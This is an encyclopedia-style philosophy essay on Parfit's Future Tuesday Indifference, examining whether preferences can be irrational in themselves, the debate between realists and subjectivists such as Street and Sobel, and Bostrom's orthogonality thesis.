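# Future Tuesday Indifference: what imagined agents with bizarre preferences show about intelligence and goals

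## Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays

Someone with Future Tuesday Indifference cares in the ordinary way about what he will experience, except that he does not care at all about pleasure or pain on any future Tuesday. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented this attitude in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to test the view, which he attributed to David Hume among others, that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on an error of belief or reasoning. Philosophers still use the case to ask whether a preference can be irrational in itself. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) quotes it in a discussion of artificial intelligence to distinguish being rational from being intelligent.

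### What Parfit stipulates

Parfit's man is a hedonist, so he plans his future by the quality of his experiences, and he plans sensibly for every day except Tuesday. When planning, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to "the mildest pain on any other day". He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday.

Parfit uses most of the description to rule out false beliefs that might explain the man's choice, because Hume's followers could readily agree that he is unreasonable if his choice rested on one.

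- The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday. If he thought that the better anaesthetist worked Tuesdays, he would be making an ordinary mistake.
- He agrees that the person in pain on Tuesday will be himself, as fully as on any other day. Parfit had his own cause to shut this door. A later part of the same book argues that personal identity is not what matters, and a reader might otherwise suppose that the man had reached some such view about his Tuesday self.
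- He has no false beliefs about time. Tuesday, he knows, is part of a conventional calendar and has an arbitrary name. He does not think the day sacred, or pain on it unreal.
- No further belief supports the indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact". This matters because people do sometimes choose the worse of two pains for intelligible purposes. They may want a penance, or want to toughen themselves against later pain, or hope to strengthen their will by sticking to a hard choice. The man has no purpose like that.
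- His indifference ends when a Tuesday arrives, and until midnight he minds pain as much as anyone else would. So the agony will be real agony and he will want it to stop. Parfit holds that nobody is irrational merely for liking or hating a sensation: he loves cold showers, others hate them, and neither side is making a mistake. A man who simply did not mind pain on Tuesdays might be safe from criticism on the same grounds. Parfit's target is one level up, in how the man chooses beforehand between pains that he will hate when they come.

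Parfit judges this pattern of concern irrational, but he uses the word more mildly than most people do. He compares the ordinary charge of irrationality to the charge of wickedness, which sits at the far end of a scale, and extends the term to whatever is "open to rational criticism", in any degree. He also foresaw the complaint that such a bizarre attitude is not worth discussing, and described some similar ones. The bias towards the near is real and common. People put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. He invented the bias towards the next year. Someone with that bias cares half as much about anything more than twelve months away, and so prefers three weeks of pain in thirteen months to two weeks of pain in eleven. He also imagines a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but will not help those a quarter of a mile further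 out. A decade later, in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he still likened the Tuesday case to the bias towards the near, though he thought it more obviously arbitrary.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom was interested in the man for a different reason, because he was asking what highly capable machines might want. He concluded that we can infer very little about that from their capability. He pictures intelligence and final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake, as the two axes of a graph. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

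He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. An agent that predicts well and picks effective means is intelligent in this sense whatever its goals are.

His examples are artificial intelligences whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips in their future lightcone, the region of space and time that their actions could reach. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example of a very capable agent with a bizarre goal. It could know a great deal about what humans value, and it would use that knowledge to get more paperclips.

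Bostrom writes "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal plays a working part in its decisions, which requires some processing power. And an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The claim concerns what is logically possible. Bostrom does not suggest that designers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they liked, though he thinks a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than a human set of values.

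Parfit's man has an ordinary concern for his own comfort, and when Tuesday comes he will wish that he had chosen otherwise, so a critic can appeal to the man's own concerns and his later regret. The paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so anyone who criticises it has to appeal to values it never had.

### Reasons, desires and motives

Whether that makes him irrational depends on what a reason is. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. A motivating reason, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), explains why somebody did it. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) gives the example of a hotel guest who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes that the hotel is on fire. The guest has a motivating reason but no normative one. He may still be rational, because on Parfit's account reasons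 depend on the facts, while rationality depends on what the agent believes.

Parfit adds that, for someone who knows all the relevant facts, what it is rational to want is the same as what there is most reason to want. The stipulations of 1984 are therefore useful in another way. Because they ensure that the man is not wrong about anything, nobody can defend him as they would defend the hotel guest, by saying that he has no good reason for his choice but is rational given his beliefs. His motivating reason is that the operation falls on a Tuesday. The dispute is over whether the agony gives him a normative reason to choose the other day.

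*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes normative realism as the idea that there are facts about what people have reason to do, prior to and independent of their deliberations. A realist can say that if the badness of agony is the source of such a fact, the agony counts against the Tuesday operation whether or not the man cares about it on Monday.

Subjectivists about reasons hold that an agent's reasons depend on that agent's desires or values. The best-known form of this view is the Humean theory of reasons, on which someone has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of her desires, and the reason comes from that desire. (Whether Hume himself believed this is disputed.) On Monday the man has no desire that the Wednesday operation would serve better, and it would frustrate his desire to avoid pain on Wednesday. So by this theory he has reason to book the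 Tuesday operation. Other subjectivists base reasons on what a person would want after learning the facts and deliberating. That does not obviously change the result, because he already knows the facts and has thought clearly.

Besides realism and subjectivism, Wallace and Kiesewetter describe Kantian constructivism. Its defenders deny that there are independent facts about reasons, but they think certain principles bind every agent simply because having a will commits one to them.

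The word "rational" divides along a similar line. Procedural rationality means having beliefs, preferences and plans that fit together, and reasoning soundly from them. In an example from Wallace and Kiesewetter, someone fails at this by reading a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. The man doesn't fail in this way on Monday, since he knows what he prefers, sees which booking will bring it about, and makes the booking. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons about what to want for its own sake, and a realist such as Parfit thinks the man fails here. A subjectivist can also use the term, but will find little to condemn in the man's preferences, since on that view his reasons come from his own desires. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense covers only part of procedural rationality,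 because an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning and still have preferences that clash.

Philosophers also attach Hume's name to a claim about psychology, which is separate from the claim about reasons. The Humean theory of motivation is that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that some desire is always needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the classical argument from this theory to the claim about reasons. A consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could move her to act, and it could move her only if she has a suitable desire, so she has a reason only if she has such a desire. A philosopher who denies that reasons must be able to move people can accept the Humean theory of motivation without accepting this conclusion.

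Parfit took something close to this position. He told Cogito that he rejected the view that reasons come from desires, and that he had not tried to reach a view about the Humean account of motivation because it seemed irrelevant to his questions. He borrowed Christine Korsgaard's example of a woman so depressed that she cares about nothing, who may still believe that she has a reason to act because she will later regret not acting. Michael Smith combines the theories more boldly. He has defended the Humean theory of motivation, but he calls his own account of reasons anti-Humean because he expects all agents to arrive at the same desires once they have full information and have resolved the conflicts among their initial desires. So one can consistently think that the man has a decisive reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, that he could know this, and that on Monday he would still feel no motivation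 to choose Wednesday instead.

### The tensed and tenseless versions

The man cares normally during Tuesdays, so his preferences change at midnight. Philosophers call this original case the tensed version because he is indifferent to Tuesdays only while they are in the future. In the tenseless version, the agent is always indifferent to what happens on Tuesdays, even during them.

| | On Monday | On Tuesday | On Wednesday |
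|---|---|---|---|
| Tensed version (Parfit's) | He cares about Wednesday's pain and not about Tuesday's | He cares about the pain he is in, as anyone would, but not about next Tuesday's | He cares about today's pain and not about next Tuesday's |
| Tenseless version | He cares about Wednesday's pain and not about Tuesday's | He does not care about the pain he is in; he does care about tomorrow's | He cares about today's pain and not about any Tuesday's, past or future |

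On Monday the two men are indistinguishable, and both book the Tuesday operation. But the tensed man is time-inconsistent, meaning that his ranking of the same options reverses merely because time has passed. Early on Tuesday, before the surgeon arrives, he would strongly prefer to move the operation to Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to the philosopher Sharon Street, reports her description of the result: the man's earlier stages plot to make his Tuesday stage suffer, and the Tuesday stage tries to undo the plot. The post adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, and that one then starts to wonder whether the earlier stages are wronging somebody. That moral question distracts from whether the preference is irrational.

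The tenseless man wants the same things every day, so he never wants to undo his earlier choices. The doubt about him is whether Tuesday pain still hurts in the way that matters, or whether he resembles a Buddhist monk who has distanced himself from the heat of the coals. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that this depends on what triggers the indifference. If his psychology runs in a cycle, with detachment arriving every seventh day whether or not he knows the date, then in a dungeon without a calendar he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it must be Tuesday. If he is instead indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays, then on a Tuesday when he has been falsely persuaded that it is Wednesday, his pain will feel as agonising as it does on other days.

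According to the post, only a man whose indifference follows his beliefs about the date has a preference about Tuesdays as such. The man with the weekly cycle may just be responding to a difference in how the pain feels, which is not a strange thing to care about. This seems right, so anyone judging "the man" needs to say which man they mean.

Parfit thinks the man is irrational, while Street argues that the tenseless man, once we imagine him in detail, is not so obviously irrational. Bostrom holds that such a man need not be less intelligent, but anyone who counts self-defeating plans as bad planning has grounds to say that the tensed man is. Smith predicts that informed and coherent agents will converge in their desires, which implies that enough reflection would change the man. The philosopher Richard Joyce, who accepts the rest of Smith's account, replies that the desires people reach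 through reflection depend on the desires they start with. Bostrom treats agents like this man as logically possible. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis respond that it is easy to describe a brilliant mind with one arbitrary blind spot, but that doing so does not show that any such mind could come about.

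## Why realists call the preference irrational

The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on any other day only because the agony will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit writes that this is no reason, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. A subjectivist can reject this, because she thinks the man's own desires determine what counts as a reason for him. To answer her, Parfit has to show that her view of reasons is false.

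1. If subjectivism is true, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire that he has now, or would have now if he knew the facts and thought clearly.
2. On Monday the man knows the facts and thinks clearly, and he has no desire that avoiding Tuesday's agony would serve.
3. So, if subjectivism is true, he has no reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony.
4. He plainly does have a reason to avoid it.
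5. So subjectivism is false.

Step 2 is true by stipulation, and step 3 follows. A subjectivist therefore has to deny that the man has any such reason or say that step 1 misdescribes her view, and philosophers have tried both responses.

The steps draw on two books. In 1984 Parfit still thought that a person's present desires usually bear on his reasons. But he also held, in what he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, that some desires are irrational and that reason may require others. He used the Tuesday man to show that some desires are irrational. By the time he spoke to Cogito, Parfit held that most good reasons for acting come from whatever gives us reason to have the desire. In *On What Matters* (2011), he set out to refute subjectivism outright.

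### Why oddity is not the fault

Hume thought that reasoning deals only with beliefs. Parfit answers that we also reason about what to do, and that a desire can go wrong by failing to give its owner a reason to act. He points out that our reason for reading a book is usually that it is witty, for example, or that it explains the causes of the First World War, and seldom that we want to read it. Desires still matter, he adds, because someone with no wish to know those causes would have no reason to read the book. But a reason is usually some respect in which a thing is worth wanting. This suggests that a person could want something that is in no respect worth wanting, or that is worth avoiding, and Parfit calls such desires irrational.

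Parfit does not call strange desires irrational if they pass the test. Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who, for no reason, wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He also doubts that couples who supposedly leap from precipices at the height of their ecstasy are clearly irrational, since ecstasy fades and they may want their lives to end at the best point. He thinks people who can't bear the squeak of chalk, though they don't mind other squeaks of much the same pitch, are odd but not irrational.

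Parfit explained most clearly in Cogito what is wrong with the Tuesday man's preference. That the agony will be much worse is a reason not to prefer it, and that it will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit's argument needs both claims. If the two pains were equally bad, always choosing the one on Tuesday would not make the man suffer more, though Parfit would still object to his caring less about one of them. If pain on a Tuesday had some merit of its own, we would have to weigh that merit against the extra suffering. As it is, every consideration favours Wednesday, yet the man chooses Tuesday. More generally, Parfit holds that concern goes wrong when it varies with a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line.

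### Whether impatience is irrational too

Parfit's other imagined people draw lines that are nearly as arbitrary. One has a bias towards the next year, and Parfit asks how it could matter so much that a pain will come in 53 weeks rather than 52. Another helps only people within a mile of his home. Parfit thinks that caring only about oneself may be deplorable without being irrational, and he sees nothing irrational in caring more about one's own community. But when one suffering stranger is just under a mile away and another just over, that difference in distance is no reason to care about them so differently.

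The common bias towards the near involves no such line. People with this bias care gradually less about a pain the further off it is, so their concern at least varies with nearness, the feature the bias favours. In 1984 Parfit allowed that it was "perhaps defensible" to treat remoteness as a reason for caring less. By 1995 he was making the same two claims about impatience as about Tuesdays: we have a reason not to postpone an ordeal if it would be worse later, and the fact that it would be further off gives us no reason to postpone it.

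In *Rationality and Time*, a paper he gave to the Aristotelian Society in 1983, Parfit had already worked out how far this criticism extends. The paper introduces Proximus, who cares more about the nearer future simply because it is nearer, knows the facts and does not regret his bias. According to Parfit, the best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less bad because it comes later. The same objection would work against the Tuesday man. But a pain is also no less bad because somebody else feels it, so anyone who uses the objection against Proximus and still puts his own pains ahead of other people's needs a further argument.

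The objection also applies to attitudes to the past. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital without knowing which of two patients he is. One had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday and has since lost the memory of it. The other will have one hour of the same surgery later today. Parfit would much rather be the patient with the ten hours behind him, and he expects most of us to agree and to deny that this is irrational. Yet it means preferring a life with far more pain because of when the pain happens. In 1995 he accepted that the objection applies to this preference. He was inclined to think that time's passage is a myth, which would leave the preference without a justification, and he doubted that a real passage of time would justify it either.

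On this diagnosis, impatience is irrational, but much of what looks like impatience is not. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) examines the requirement to give no weight in itself to when benefits and harms occur within a life. A person can meet this requirement and still discount a distant pain because it may never happen. Someone who puts off the dentist because the tooth may get better by itself does not share Proximus's preference. A person can also spend more on the prime of his life if money will buy more happiness then, or arrange for good things to come late if a life that improves is better as a whole.

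People's choices don't show who is biased towards the near. In one of Parfit's examples, a treatment will be half as painful if the patient waits a year, and the patient cares half as much about anything a year away. The postponed treatment therefore troubles him only a quarter as much as immediate treatment would, so his bias favours waiting. He may still choose to have the treatment today, at twice the pain, because he cannot face a year of dread.

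Parfit criticizes caring less about a pain merely because it is distant, so a realist who agrees with him must say that most people are somewhat irrational. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2019) finds that hard to believe. He points out that people give the future widely varying weights and that nobody counts it exactly as heavily as the present. We are usually quick to denounce irrationality in others, but we don't denounce this. Shemmer is arguing against a fellow subjectivist, but his point applies equally to Parfit.

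Parfit's mild sense of "irrational" makes the charge less harsh. People criticise themselves for putting off an ordeal when they know that the delay will make it worse, and even Hume, who thought that no preference was contrary to reason, called this tendency a "natural infirmity" that he might very much regret. But the comparison can also be used against the charge. A reader who is more confident that ordinary impatience is acceptable than that distance in time is no reason to care less will start to wonder whether arbitrariness is enough to make the man's preference irrational.

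### The agony argument

The central case in *On What Matters* no longer depends on the day of the week. In the version that Sobel (2011) quotes from a 2009 draft in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, someone knows that a future event would cause him a period of agony, but even after ideal deliberation he has no desire to avoid it. Subjectivism implies that he has no reason to avoid the agony or to want to avoid it. Parfit thinks he has both reasons, and this is the only one of his three arguments against subjectivism that he calls decisive. "Agony" here has to mean a wholly unpleasant state. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, adds that a masochist who gets pleasure by way of pain is not a counterexample, because he can weigh the pleasure against the pain.

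The later case leaves out Tuesday and concerns someone who is indifferent to all future agony. Subjectivists can't fault him for incoherence, as they can the man who is indifferent only to pain on future Tuesdays. Chappell explains that a sophisticated subjectivist can object to the first man's combination of desires without objecting to any one of them. He minds pain on Wednesdays, and pain on Tuesdays feels no different, so he ought to mind both. Michael Smith had argued in this way that the man's desires are less coherent and unified than other people's. The man could remove the incoherence by becoming indifferent to all future agony, but Chappell says this would only compound his error.

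Parfit also denied that subjectivists had any right to call the Tuesday preference arbitrary. In the passage that Sobel quotes, he argues that a preference is arbitrary when no fact about its object gives us a reason for it. So anyone who calls the Tuesday preference arbitrary, but approves of the usual preference for less pain, must believe that we have a reason to care less about an ordeal if it is less painful, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. Subjectivists deny that facts about the ordeal can give us such reasons by themselves. If Parfit is right about that, he cannot offer the arbitrariness of the preference as neutral evidence for realism, since only someone who already accepts that such facts can give us reasons can see it as arbitrary in his sense. The agony argument doesn't depend on the preference being arbitrary.

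### Disliking a pain and wanting to avoid it

Parfit argues that someone could be indifferent to agony on a future Tuesday even if nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop. He grants that the person will want the agony to stop once he is in it, but says he may still have no desire beforehand to avoid it. Earlier in the same draft, Parfit distinguishes disliking a sensation while having it from wanting not to be in the state of having a sensation that one dislikes, and calls the second a "meta-hedonic" desire.

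Disliking a sensation differs in several ways from wanting not to have a sensation we dislike. The desire can be fulfilled, either because the sensation ends or because we stop minding it, but a dislike can't be fulfilled. We can dislike only what we are feeling now, but we can want to avoid a pain that is years away. And we have no reasons for our likes and dislikes, which are simply how we react, whereas we do have reasons to want not to be in agony. On this account, having a sensation and disliking it is bad, but the sensation itself is not.

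This distinction shows where the Tuesday man goes wrong. On Monday he cannot dislike Tuesday's pain, because he isn't having it yet. He could want to avoid it, and that is the attitude he lacks. On Tuesday he will dislike the sensation, for no reason and without needing one, and his dislike will make the state a bad one. So Parfit can say that the agony will be real, that the man's indifference to it beforehand is psychologically possible, and that the indifference is a mistake. (He does not need to say that recognising the mistake would move the man to do anything.)

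Sobel thinks the distinction proves too little, because disliking may differ from meta-hedonic desire and still be another kind of desire, one about how a present sensation feels. He says that to find out which of two experiences someone likes more, we would have to ask which she prefers for its own feel, and that seems to be a question about her desires. Roger Crisp offers the counterexample of a person who has never been in serious pain, who might want her first experience of it for the novelty and not enjoy it at all. Sobel replies that she wants the novelty, not the feel.

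Sobel also thinks that subjectivists should give authority to desires that are accurately informed about their objects. If dislikes are desires, they meet this condition better than any others, because the person is having the sensation she dislikes. He had been challenging Parfit on this point for some time. *Pain for Objectivists* (Sobel 2005) argued that nobody had yet produced a plausible rival to the view that our reasons in matters of taste rest on our desires.

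A realist does not need to win this exchange. In the same volume as Sobel's reply, Chris Heathwood argues that pleasure could consist in having certain desires, and could give us reasons, even if desires never give reasons in the relevant way. Sobel reports that Parfit, in conversation, was inclined to put less weight on the claim that dislikes are not desires and more on the claim that subjectivists cannot appeal to future desires. But Parfit still needed the claim about dislikes for another argument, that desires never provide reasons.

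### The desires he will have on Tuesday

The man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes. Parfit says the subjectivists he is discussing don't claim that this future desire already gives him a reason on Monday, and couldn't claim it given their other assumptions. They base reasons on present desires, and he regards a theory that counts a person's desires at all times as very different.

Sobel complains that this is a stipulation, and guesses that it comes from Bernard Williams's view that a reason must be capable of motivating the person who has it, at least after sound deliberation. A desire the man will have only tomorrow can't explain what he does today. In an earlier draft of his book, Parfit attributed this view to some subjectivists to justify the restriction, but in the later draft he kept the restriction without the justification.

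Most subjectivists accept the restriction anyway. Shemmer calls them currentists, and counts John Mackie, Williams, Harry Frankfurt, Mark Schroeder and Sharon Street among them. His example is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope and doesn't care that a fall might put him in a wheelchair. A currentist can say he has a reason to be careful if being careful would serve some present desire, such as a general wish for his own future well-being. Most people have a wish like that, and currentists use this to explain why Parfit's judgement seems so obvious. But Parfit stipulates that the Tuesday man has no such wish about Tuesdays, so a currentist must reject step 4 and say that the man has no reason to avoid the agony.

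Sobel accepts step 4 and rejects step 1. He agrees that we all have reason to avoid future agony, and thinks subjectivists can explain this with what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. If a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring that about. On Tuesday the man's dislike of the pain will give him a reason to be free of it, so on Monday he has a reason to prevent it by booking Wednesday. None of his desires on Monday favours this, but the reason still comes from one of his own attitudes.

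Sobel argues that this view is still subjectivist, because subjectivists always needed some principles that hold for people whether or not they care about them. For example, someone who has a reason to achieve an end has a reason to take the means, even if he has no wish to be efficient. The transfer principle favours no end over any other, and applies to whatever the person will care about. Parfit suggested in conversation that a properly procedural requirement governs only what goes into deliberation, whereas a requirement to care now about one's later concerns governs what comes out. Sobel replies that everybody accepts as procedural the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and that rule also governs what comes out. He advises subjectivists to keep the view even if it no longer deserves to be called subjectivism.

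Nagel had earlier raised a difficulty for positions like this. If my later self's concerns bind me now, it is not obvious why other people's concerns don't. Parfit had raised the same difficulty for the critic of Proximus, who wants to give no weight to timing but great weight to the difference between persons. Sobel replies that a person exists through time, so Tuesday's concerns belong to the same agent who is choosing on Monday, and a stranger's do not.

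Shemmer doubts that this settles the matter. My birthday in ten years is mine, he says, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. The two sides disagree about whether a person deliberating on Monday should count Tuesday's concerns, so Sobel cannot support the principle by saying that it serves the agent's concerns. Shemmer also finds the principle's results implausible. Suppose someone will one day lose his intellectual interests and live for money, a life that does not attract him now. It would be strange if he had to start working now for the success of that life. Sobel admits that cases where a person's present values oppose his later ones need more discussion.

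Tuesday's agony is a much easier case for him, because on Monday the man is only indifferent to the wish to be out of pain, not opposed to it.

Shemmer takes a position between the two camps. He holds that reasons come from present desires, but that a person may be justified in adopting a policy of heeding his future interests, and in protecting it from his passing desires as a constitution protects certain laws from ordinary majorities. This gives future reasons authority for some people, some of the time. It gives the Tuesday man little reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday if nothing he cares about on Monday would support such a policy for Tuesdays. Shemmer does not share the judgement that future agony always gives a person present reasons.

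Chappell defends Parfit against Sobel. He says the transfer principle may supply a reason to act but leaves subjectivists without a reason to *want* to avoid agony, because they take our wants as given. Sobel has a fair answer, since he thinks Tuesday's desire gives the man a reason on Monday both to prevent the agony and to want it not to happen. Chappell's other point is stronger. On Sobel's view, the desire to be out of agony matters only because the person has it, so an equally strong desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it at all, would matter just as much. To Chappell, the desire to avoid agony seems warranted in a way that those desires are not.

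Sobel could reply that Parfit, too, thinks we have no reason to dislike the sensations we dislike, yet still lets those dislikes give us reasons. Parfit and Sobel agree that the Tuesday man has a reason on Monday to avoid the agony, because he will dislike the sensation when he feels it. They would also agree about the tenseless man if he really doesn't dislike the sensation on Tuesdays, because he would then not be in agony on either account. Future Tuesday Indifference is a serious problem for subjectivists who count only present desires, but it cannot decide between realism and a subjectivism that counts later ones.

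### A judgement about a case

Parfit offers no independent argument for step 4. He thinks it undeniable that the nature of agony gives us reason to want to be spared it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of *Reasons and Persons*, complained that Parfit gives little help in seeing whether there are general criteria for judging how rational people's ultimate aims are. The rule against arbitrary lines is a start towards one. But to apply it we must already know which differences matter, and we know by judgement that a pain's intensity matters and its date does not.

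Parfit told Cogito that if there can't be reasons for caring about things, we ought to conclude that there can't be reasons for believing things either, and then we might as well give up both philosophy and science. This is a reply to people who find such reasons too strange to exist, such as Mackie, who thought objective values would be too queer to be part of the universe. It is a weaker reply to a subjectivist who accepts reasons for acting but derives them from desires.

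Subjectivists rely on judgements about cases just as Parfit does, so this reliance is not a special weakness of his argument. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, begins from people who love a particular whisky or prefer flannel pyjamas to cotton, and assumes, very plausibly, that each has a reason to choose what she favours. The judgement about agony is about as secure as such judgements get, and Sobel grants it at the outset even though he is defending subjectivism. Many subjectivists are willing to say that people who don't care about morality have no reason to be moral, but far fewer are comfortable saying that people who don't care about agony have no reason to avoid it.

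Most people will agree that something is wrong with the Tuesday man, but realists also need to show that he has a reason to avoid the agony, and that this reason doesn't come from any desire of his, present or future. The blog post *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) describes the agony argument as persuasive but more ambitious than necessary, because it opposes nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all, as well as subjectivists. A more modest argument would attack only the positive claims that subjectivism entails. For the Tuesday man, the question would then be whether he has a reason to choose the agony, leaving open whether he has a reason to avoid it. A currentist has to say that he does have a reason to choose it, since booking the agony for Tuesday spares him a mild pain on Wednesday and sacrifices nothing he cares about on Monday. That is harder to believe than the claim that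 he merely lacks a reason to avoid it.

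## Why Humeans deny that it is irrational

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good. Parfit's man does this when he chooses agony on Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Hume said the same of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, and of accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

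Hume argued for this from his view of reason. Reason finds out what is true and false, and a belief conflicts with reason when it misrepresents the facts. But he thought a passion doesn't represent anything. An angry person is no more making a claim about the world than someone who is thirsty or over five feet tall, so anger can't be mistaken. Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't achieve their end. In both cases, he said, the fault lies in the belief. Parfit's stipulations exclude both cases, since the man has no false beliefs and booking Tuesday gets him what he wants.

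On this argument, passions can't conflict with reason because they represent nothing. But then they can't accord with reason either, so nobody is more reasonable for wanting to be out of pain. Many Humeans today, including Sharon Street, are unwilling to accept that. Street thinks there are truths about what people have reason to do, and that people are often wrong about them. She also thinks a person's reasons ultimately depend on what that person values, so a consistent man who doesn't value avoiding pain on Tuesdays may have no reason to avoid it then.

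### Imagining the man in detail

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, characters whose values are bizarre but consistent with each other and with the facts. Philosophers use them as counterexamples to views like hers, on which reasons come from an agent's values. Such views imply that an agent with crazy values has reason to do crazy things, which sounds false. Street accepts this implication but questions the reaction to it. Parfit describes his case in only a few lines, and readers who fill in the rest from their own lives will picture an ordinary person on the operating table. So Street describes the man more fully and asks whether he still seems irrational.

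The tensed man is a poor test because his stages conflict, and a reader may be appalled by what the earlier ones do to the Tuesday stage rather than by any irrationality. Street therefore turns to a tenseless man, whom she calls Indy. Some odd evolutionary history has made him detached from pain for part of each week, which happens to fall on Tuesdays. He still feels the sensation then, but lacks the meta-hedonic desire to be out of it. He is calm during surgery, and just as calm when he looks forward to it or back on it. He is like a patient who books surgery for the hours when the anaesthetic will be working. Street argues that, described this way, he is not so obviously irrational.

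In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell says he thinks Indy seems sane only because he may be choosing the day on which he will suffer less, as almost anyone would in his place. This point doesn't depend on whether a pain that nobody minds can still be agony. In what Chappell considers the pure version of the case, the man's indifference depends on his beliefs about the date, and his psychology is otherwise the same every day of the week.

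Even this man is a problem, because on a Tuesday when he knows the date he may detach himself from the pain, as Indy does. Chappell closes that gap with an experience machine, a device that can give its user any experience in full. The man has two options:

1. Wait until Tuesday, when the machine will give him intense suffering. It will also do whatever is needed to stop him distancing himself from it, such as making him believe that it is Wednesday.
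2. Wait until Wednesday, when the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Chappell asks whether Indy will choose intense suffering on a Tuesday or moderate suffering on another day. Someone who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses the intense suffering, by definition. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. He had never had to show it, because he could always ignore Tuesday's pain. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell says his apparent reasonableness was an illusion.

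Street could let Indy choose Wednesday. Indy would still behave much like Parfit's man, and it would still be unfair to call Indy irrational. But Street would no longer be defending future Tuesday indifference, since Indy would care about suffering and not about dates.

A Humean does better to defend the man who chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday. On Monday he prefers it, and on Wednesday, when he learns what day the machine ran, he doesn't mind. While it is running he desperately wants it to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday. By his own standards, he would not mind if he knew the truth. So every judgement he makes knowing the facts supports his choice, and the one that opposes it depends on a false belief, which Hume would not count against him. Chappell is right that this man doesn't resemble a sensible hedonist trying to suffer as little as possible. But a Humean claims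 only that his values are consistent and that his choice rests on no mistake of fact.

The reply keeps the man consistent but weakens Street's method. Indy seemed less irrational as the description became more detailed, whereas the man in the machine seems more irrational, because we can imagine his suffering perfectly well and his later shrug makes it seem worse. One reader of Chappell's post, who had doubted Parfit because he had always pictured the Buddhist version, now agreed that the purer man was irrational. But he added that he was still filling in details that careful thought might rule out. The Humean can press that doubt. Otherwise she has to argue from her theory of reasons that the man has no reason to avoid the suffering, however bad it looks.

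### How values give rise to reasons

Street calls her theory metaethical constructivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces such views with a question adapted from Plato, which asks whether we value things because they are valuable or they are valuable because we value them. Realists give the first answer and constructivists give the second. On Street's definition, a fact is a reason for you to do something if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons.

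Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains that this scrutiny starts from everything the agent values, adds the facts, including those the agent doesn't know, and works out what follows. It uses only the rules that a person must follow to count as valuing things at all. Suppose that Joe says he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason to catch it. Street would say that Joe isn't making a judgement about his reasons at all, just as a "parent" without children isn't a parent. Likewise, no one can judge that there is a reason to do something while judging that there is none.

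She illustrates this with two simple organisms, each with a single value. One values its survival and the other its death. If both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison. The first organism can therefore be wrong about what to eat, but neither can be wrong to value what it does, because it has no other values by which to judge that one.

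Constructivism doesn't give people whatever reasons they think they have. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts another of Street's examples, in which a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that only a plane will get her there in time. She has a reason to take the plane. Parfit's man could be wrong in the same way. If the Tuesday operation would leave him in pain until Friday, he has a reason to avoid it whether or not he has thought of that, because he cares about pain on those later days. Real agony usually affects later days, and this may account for some of our confidence that he is making a mistake. But in Parfit's case the Tuesday booking serves the man's concerns better overall, even after any such effects, so it follows from his values and the facts that he has most reason to book Tuesday.

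A critic who agrees with Michael Smith that the man's desires lack unity may want Street to require more coherence than she does, so that the man's concern about pain on Wednesdays counts against his indifference to pain on Tuesdays. Street can't easily add such a rule, because each of her rules has to be one that a person must meet to value anything at all, and a person who minds pain on six days of the week plainly does value something.

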